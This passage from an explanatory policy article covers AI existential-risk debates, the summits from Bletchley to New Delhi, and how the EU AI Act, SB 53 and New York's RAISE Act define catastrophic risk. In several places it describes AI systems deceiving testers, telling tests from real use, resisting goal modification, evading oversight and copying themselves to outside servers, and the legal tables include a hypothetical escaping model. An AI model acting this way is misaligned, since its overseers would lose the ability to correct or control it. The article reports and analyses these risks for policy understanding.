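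One objection to the rule is that it would forbid almost anything, since a person can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh its improbability. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that the estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The surveys show that these estimates are also very unreliable, but an unreliable estimate of 3% does not justify confidence that the true figure is below one in 10 million.

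The rule is less useful for deciding what to do next. It leaves out AI's benefits, even though passengers accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere. It also provides no way to divide a budget between extinction and present harms. Price recommends working on both together, because the same regulators will have to handle both and decisions made now may limit later ones. Hendrycks said much the same in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which called it crucial to address the harm people were already suffering.

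### The causal claim, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics had made the distraction argument mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, so they wrote it out formally. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

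| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Main doubt about the cause or the result |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly. Academics and politicians are prominent too | Rich industries have this influence anyway |
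| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence. Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 over biased and inaccurate pictures | Frightening people may bring regulation sooner |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Little evidence. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | The veto suggests that the talk had limited influence |

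They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data could reduce discrimination without helping to control a superintelligence.

The reconstruction is useful because it shows how many separate things the critics need to prove. Its rebuttals are weaker than the conclusion suggests. A company that withdraws an embarrassing product shows that it protects its brand, but it may still divert attention in other cases. One governor's decisions are weak evidence about legislators elsewhere. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The formal version also covers only distraction, so it omits Gebru's point about who is accountable.

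### Headlines shown to 10,800 people

Some critics explain how this distraction could occur. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people copy one another in deciding where to direct it. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that privacy violations and misinformation look trivial next to the annihilation of humanity, so "why worry about algorithmic bias"?

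If warnings about extinction distract from present harms, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this prediction in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

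The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked about "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third study.

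The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this, and a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
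| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven figures for immediate harm also rose, though only one rise was significant. Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

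The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study. A drop is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right, though this one narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true change there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. This range is consistent with a slight distraction effect, but not with one as large as the second study suggested.

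In the impact ratings, participants gave existential and immediate risks roughly the same score for how significant they would be if they happened. They probably gave high scores to anything serious, rather than judging that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software. A scale that can't separate the two may also miss small shifts between them.

Reading five headlines in one sitting also poorly reproduces the experience of following months of news coverage. Hoes was suitably cautious in a university press release by Huber, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

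### Money and laws

Critics such as Richards were worried about institutions as well as individuals, but the Zurich experiments did not involve institutions. Survey participants can rate every danger 10 out of 10, whereas foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treats it as an open question whether warnings about existential risk distract from present harms. It weighs the Zurich result against work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out well-documented harms.

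The available evidence on funding gives the critics little support. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted $0.57 million over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, after both letters, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's annual support for the institute Gebru had founded rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Funding did not collapse after the letters, but nobody knows what the foundations would have given without them, and foundations often plan grants many months ahead.

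The evidence from governments is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. The British summit a few days later concentrated on the extreme ones, which makes it the critics' best example. Swoboda and colleagues defend that choice by comparing it with climate summits, which deal with global warming and leave local air pollution to national governments. This defence works only if national governments then deal with the other harms from AI.

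*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords judged fears about human existence exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The Lords said these fears must not distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The article adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk can attract investment to the digital economy while leaving people elsewhere to bear its harms. This complaint is about whose suffering counts, so figures on American philanthropy can't settle it.

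Specialists do not seem to have become fixated on a single danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. The five-year limit favours near-term harms, so the result is weak evidence of how the same experts see the longer run.

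Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

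## The Bletchley Declaration and the summits after it

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Newsio (2023) quotes her as saying AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated". According to ANSA (2023), she proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

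Seven weeks later, governments met at Bletchley Park, the English country house where Turing and Good had worked as codebreakers. They issued the Bletchley Declaration, the first international statement on the risks of the most advanced AI. It does not use the word "extinction".

### Who advised the British government

Britain, the host, had taken up the subject quickly. Its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation mentioned existential risk only briefly, as a high-impact but low-probability danger. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Sunak announced the summit two weeks later.

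The government also set up a taskforce on advanced models under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in April 2023 against a race to "God-like AI". Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Clarke (2023) reported in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* that several people and organisations around the taskforce had ties to effective altruism. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the event had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

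Those ties help explain why loss of control was on the agenda, but they explain less about the final wording, which had to satisfy 28 governments.

British ministers were blunter in their own speeches. On 26 October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over this right now. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in a speech at Guildhall that the government could not dismiss experts who warned of "risks of humans losing control".

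### The text of the declaration

In its strongest sentence, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the best at the time.

The signatories wrote of "potential" for catastrophic harm without committing to a probability or defining "catastrophic". A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would probably qualify, and so would the death of everyone. They left out the test in Bostrom's definition, which is whether humanity could ever recover. Someone could therefore agree to this wording whether they put the chance of extinction at zero or at 50%.

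The declaration warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This could describe a superintelligence that resists being switched off or a customer-service program that offers refunds against company policy. The phrase also doesn't specify whose intent counts. The signatories explained the danger by saying that the models' capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This argument rests on a lack of knowledge about the models and is much easier to agree on than Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

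The Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern. An earlier paragraph of the declaration lists fairness, bias, privacy and other familiar problems and calls them all "critically important", so the text covers present harms even if the summit's agenda neglected them. It does not mention superintelligence or military AI, and it sets no limit on what companies may build. It assigns developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but no legal duty, and it recommends regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate".

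The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and the European Union, but not Russia. Getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was the summit's main diplomatic achievement, and the vague wording probably made it possible. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan told the delegates not to get comfortable with "this Overton window", meaning the range of views politicians can safely express.

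In a speech in London on the summit's first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, objected that its subject was too narrow. She acknowledged that AI might endanger humanity's existence, but then described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" In Bostrom's scheme his loss is personal in scope, at the opposite end of the scale from an existential risk. Harris used the word to claim equal attention for such harms, as critics of the 2023 open letters had done in other terms.

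### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. At each summit they agreed on a new text that described the gravest risk differently from the one before.

| Summit text | Gravest risk it describes | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Signed | Signed | Signed |
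| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "Severe risks", including from systems that could "evade human oversight" | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Security and trust, in general terms | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The South Korean hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety on the agenda, and the leaders' declaration called all three "inter-related goals". But the ministers' statement was more specific about loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration had been. It mentioned systems that might manipulate or deceive people, get around safeguards, or copy and adapt themselves without permission, all of which a laboratory can test for.

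Sixteen companies made a separate promise in Seoul. Each would decide in advance what level of severe risk was intolerable and, in the extreme case, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. This was the closest any commitment from these summits came to a conditional halt, but it was voluntary and each company set its own threshold. The sixteen included a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, although China's government did not join the ministers' statement.

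The French organisers of the Paris meeting replaced "safety" in its title with "action". They wanted concrete projects and a wider agenda that included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. About 60 countries endorsed a statement that praised the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul but did not repeat the warnings about catastrophe or control.

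The British government said it refused to sign because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States refused for different reasons. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vice-President JD Vance told the summit, saying he had come to talk about opportunity. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He said safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether those rules would serve the public or the company.

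Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought AI might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and he wanted the next summit to treat misuse and the dangers of AI acting autonomously as central issues. Bengio, who does not run an AI company, also complained that leaders had not taken major risks seriously enough.

Vance's suspicion of incumbent companies was reasonable, and delay does harm if AI brings cures and growth. But neither point tells us whether people could control the systems Amodei described. A government could agree with Vance about regulatory capture and still want independent tests for deception, since someone other than the companies could run them.

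India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around "people, planet and progress", with more attention to what poorer countries could gain from AI. At least 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration. The United States was one of them, even though the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The commitments were voluntary, so signing placed few constraints on the United States.

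The texts became milder as more countries joined, but the need for wider agreement can't fully explain the change, because Seoul produced the most explicit text with almost as many signatories as Bletchley. China's absence from the Seoul statement may have made agreement easier, and the change of US administration in January 2025 clearly made later agreement harder. None of the governments said that new evidence had made the risk look smaller.

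### Institutes without "safety" in their names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. The British institute's functions were testing advanced systems, researching safety and sharing information with other countries. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* quotes an official description that gives "techniques to analyse training data for bias" as an example of the testing.

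On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

This is better evidence for the charge of distraction than anything in the Zurich experiments, because a government explicitly set aside a present harm to concentrate on severe ones. But fraud and child abuse are present harms too, and the government may have dropped bias mainly because the new US administration was hostile to such work. The institute continued to research loss of control despite its new name, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for work on keeping advanced AI systems under control.

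The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long. The center was to examine "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A strict reading of that phrase would exclude human extinction, which nobody can demonstrate in advance, but a looser one would allow the center to study warning signs, such as a model that deceives its testers. That December, the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and became a network for AI "measurement, evaluation and science".

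### A report that could mention extinction

The Bletchley summit also produced something like the panel von der Leyen had wanted. The British government told Parliament in its statement on the summit's results that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by 96 experts, came out shortly before the Paris summit.

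The report defines loss of control as a hypothetical future in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In the passive form it describes, people stop supervising systems properly, perhaps because they trust them too much or because the systems work too fast to follow. In the active form, which is the only one that requires something like Bostrom's treacherous turn, the systems undermine supervision, for example by hiding what they are doing.

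The experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. They disagreed about the next several years, and the report sets out their views without averaging them. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. Some experts took seriously outcomes as bad as what the report calls the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity".

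The word that governments had avoided at every summit appeared in a report they had commissioned. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but Bengio's experts had full discretion over what they wrote, so they could record disagreements that diplomats would have tried to hide in the wording.

The second edition, published in February 2026, defines loss of control to include cases where regaining control would be possible but extremely costly. This makes the term broader than existential risk, which requires permanent damage. The more than 100 experts who contributed still disagreed about how likely such scenarios were. They reported that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at dangerous levels. They also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which an AI would need to do to carry out Bostrom's treacherous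 turn. The United States declined to back this edition.

### "Super intelligence" as a diplomatic term

Seven months later, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Their officials had met on the subject once before, in Geneva in May 2024, without much result. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to try again. Economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026), and President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week.

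The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a direct channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. Because the term here covers any AI, its use in an official document doesn't show that either government accepts Bostrom's argument. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

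Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

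An incident channel is well suited to that last purpose. If an AI system in one country attacked a power grid in the other without orders, a quick call might stop the victim from retaliating. The channel would be much less useful against a superintelligence that had already escaped control. Berkowitz also notes that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). In 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed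 more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The Manchester Compact

In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee why he thought an agreement was urgent.

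His evidence was a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's main conclusions. The institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It also wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

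The official summary, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), quotes Burnham as saying the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". This wording is much firmer than the institute's letter. He told the committee that it was "not all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

In 2009 the AAAI's panel wanted to reassure the public about self-improving AI, which Burnham later made the main reason for seeking an international agreement. His official statement, however, discusses the risk in terms of control and does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

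The proposed "Manchester Compact" has four parts. The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers would have to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. The last is a promise that AI will serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

The opening phrase is almost the same as the firmest demand in the 2015 open letter. That demand is harder to meet in 2026, because the government's own institute has warned that nobody has reliable evidence that they could meet it for much more powerful systems. If governments took the phrase literally, they might have to stop companies from building such systems until that evidence existed, which Burnham has not proposed.

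The G20 works by consensus, so the compact needs support from both Washington and Beijing. Xi's remarks about human control are consistent with it, but Trump had rejected global rules eleven days before Burnham spoke. A voluntary text might still win American support, as the one in New Delhi did. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will not host the leaders' summit until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

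## How laws in Europe, California and New York define the risk

The promises that governments and companies made at the summits were voluntary. Over the same years, legislators were writing laws backed by fines, which needed terms a court could apply. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act all cover the developers of the most capable models, but none regulates "existential risk" under that name.

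In a 2022 act, Congress defined an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. The act requires federal officials to assess and plan for global catastrophes, but it puts no duties on AI companies. The laws that put duties on these companies use the term "systemic risk" in Europe and "catastrophic risk" in California and New York.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

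The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, when they pose a systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the European market, because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model.

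The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Human extinction would qualify as a harm to society as a whole, and a wave of disinformation might too.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is over the European threshold but well under the 10^26 that California and New York use.

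The main advantage of such a threshold is that officials can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do, but it goes out of date quickly. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was written on the assumption that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Its expert drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing the fear of an AI takeover in Recital 110. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties. This one repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Its last example is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", which is a much smaller harm than human extinction.

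Companies with models in this class must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
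- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people

The chapter defines the second risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. Three of these closely resemble the intermediate goals that Bostrom expected almost any superintelligence to pursue, so European regulation reflects his argument without using his term for the outcome.

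Each signatory decides in advance how much risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, the company must add safeguards and assess it again. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. The chapter allows it to base this estimate on forecasts and surveys.

Signing the code is voluntary. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the act. Under the Commission's timetable, which the Portuguese trade agency AICEP reprinted in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement began in August 2026 for new models and begins a year later for older ones.

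### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm" from models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Certain cyberattacks and crimes also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, as did other harms of similar severity. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

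Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict rules to large models even when they did something basic and harmless.

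A year later Newsom signed a law with the same compute threshold. The main change was in what it required of companies. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, after the veto he had convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk in two parts. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

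- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Some summaries treat the two parts of the definition as one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists escape from control as a catastrophic risk in its own right, but under the statute it counts only if it could cause death, injury or damage on the required scale.

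Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use every three months.

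Under SB 53, each company sets its own thresholds for danger, and the law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own rules, fails to report or misleads the public. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final act only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

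### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost its strictest provisions in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, defined as killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing at least $1 billion in damage. Willkie (2025), a law firm's summary, reports fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

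Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). This halved the number of victims needed for an event to count as a catastrophe. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the ban.

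New York is still stricter than California in a few respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting rules without new legislation.

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
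| Term | Systemic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | No figure | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | No figure | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Training compute | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
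| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable for new models | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Three disasters under four texts

The definitions give different results in particular cases, even though they look similar in a table. Three hypothetical cases show the differences. In the first, terrorists kill 60 people with the help of a frontier model. In the second, a model under test copies itself to an outside server, and staff delete the copy before it harms anyone. In the third, companies, armies and governments hand more decisions to AI each decade until people can no longer take them back.

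| Case | EU act and Code | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve agent kills 60 people | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hackers use a model to disable a hospital, and 60 patients die | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A model escapes and harms nobody | Covered | Covered if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm | Companies must plan for it, but often need not report it |
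| Decisions pass to AI over decades | Possibly covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Legislators had the nerve agent most clearly in mind. Even in that case, the two state laws make an exception for a model that only repeated information people could easily find elsewhere. The state can fine a large developer that broke its own framework, lied or failed to report, but neither law makes the developer pay for the deaths. The victims' families would have to sue under ordinary liability law, which both acts leave in place.

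SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a cyberattack only when a model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If human hackers direct the attack in the hospital case, the 60 deaths probably fall outside both laws' definitions, however much the model helped. SB 1047 would have covered precise instructions for such an attack, and the European Code covers a model that makes large-scale attacks easier.

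European rules are also the clearest about a model that escapes. The Code's glossary calls this "self-exfiltration", and signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In California and New York, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company would therefore probably have to report an escape if the model tricked its overseers, but probably not if it found an unsecured connection.

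SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill both counted incidents that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Dropping that provision was arguably a bigger loss than the lower fines, because a government would want to hear about a harmless escape as a warning before one causes harm.

The state laws do not cover the slow transfer of decisions to AI, since they require a single incident. It fits the European Code's definition of loss of control only loosely, because an engineer could still switch off any particular model even if society could no longer manage without the systems as a whole. But signatories must also look for risks beyond the four the Code lists, and consider concentration of power, harm to democracy and changes that are hard to reverse. A company could do this conscientiously and still conclude, perhaps correctly, that its latest model makes little difference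 on its own.

### Enforceable, speculative or too narrow

Supporters of these laws see the change of wording as an improvement. A judge can more easily decide whether a company published a framework and followed it than whether it put humanity's long-term potential at risk. The threshold is also a minimum, so an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone easily meets it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* calls the act "a pretty great step" and expresses hope that later laws will build on it.

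The numbers in these laws are imprecise in practice. People can count deaths after a disaster, but a developer has to judge the risk beforehand, and neither California nor New York says how probable a disaster must be for the risk to be "material". A lawyer could argue that even the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction is material, or that the AI experts' 3% is not. In practice, a state's attorney general can enforce honesty and consistency much more easily than safety.

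Other critics think the laws already take speculation too seriously. California's legislators listed loss of control beside hacking and biological attacks in their findings, although experts disagree about whether loss of control will ever happen on a catastrophic scale. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing restrictions on extinction estimates. Their objection is stronger against SB 1047, which could have blocked a model's release, than against laws that mainly require companies to publish assessments and report incidents.

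People who fear extinction have the opposite complaint. SB 53 puts an incident that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills eight billion, with the same maximum fine. That fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, so a law against extinction can work only by changing what companies do beforehand. The quality of the early warnings therefore matters more than whether the threshold is 50 deaths or 100.

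### Lawsuits and federal bills

Some campaigners want courts to go further than legislators did. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. The California and New York laws give these groups little help, because only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

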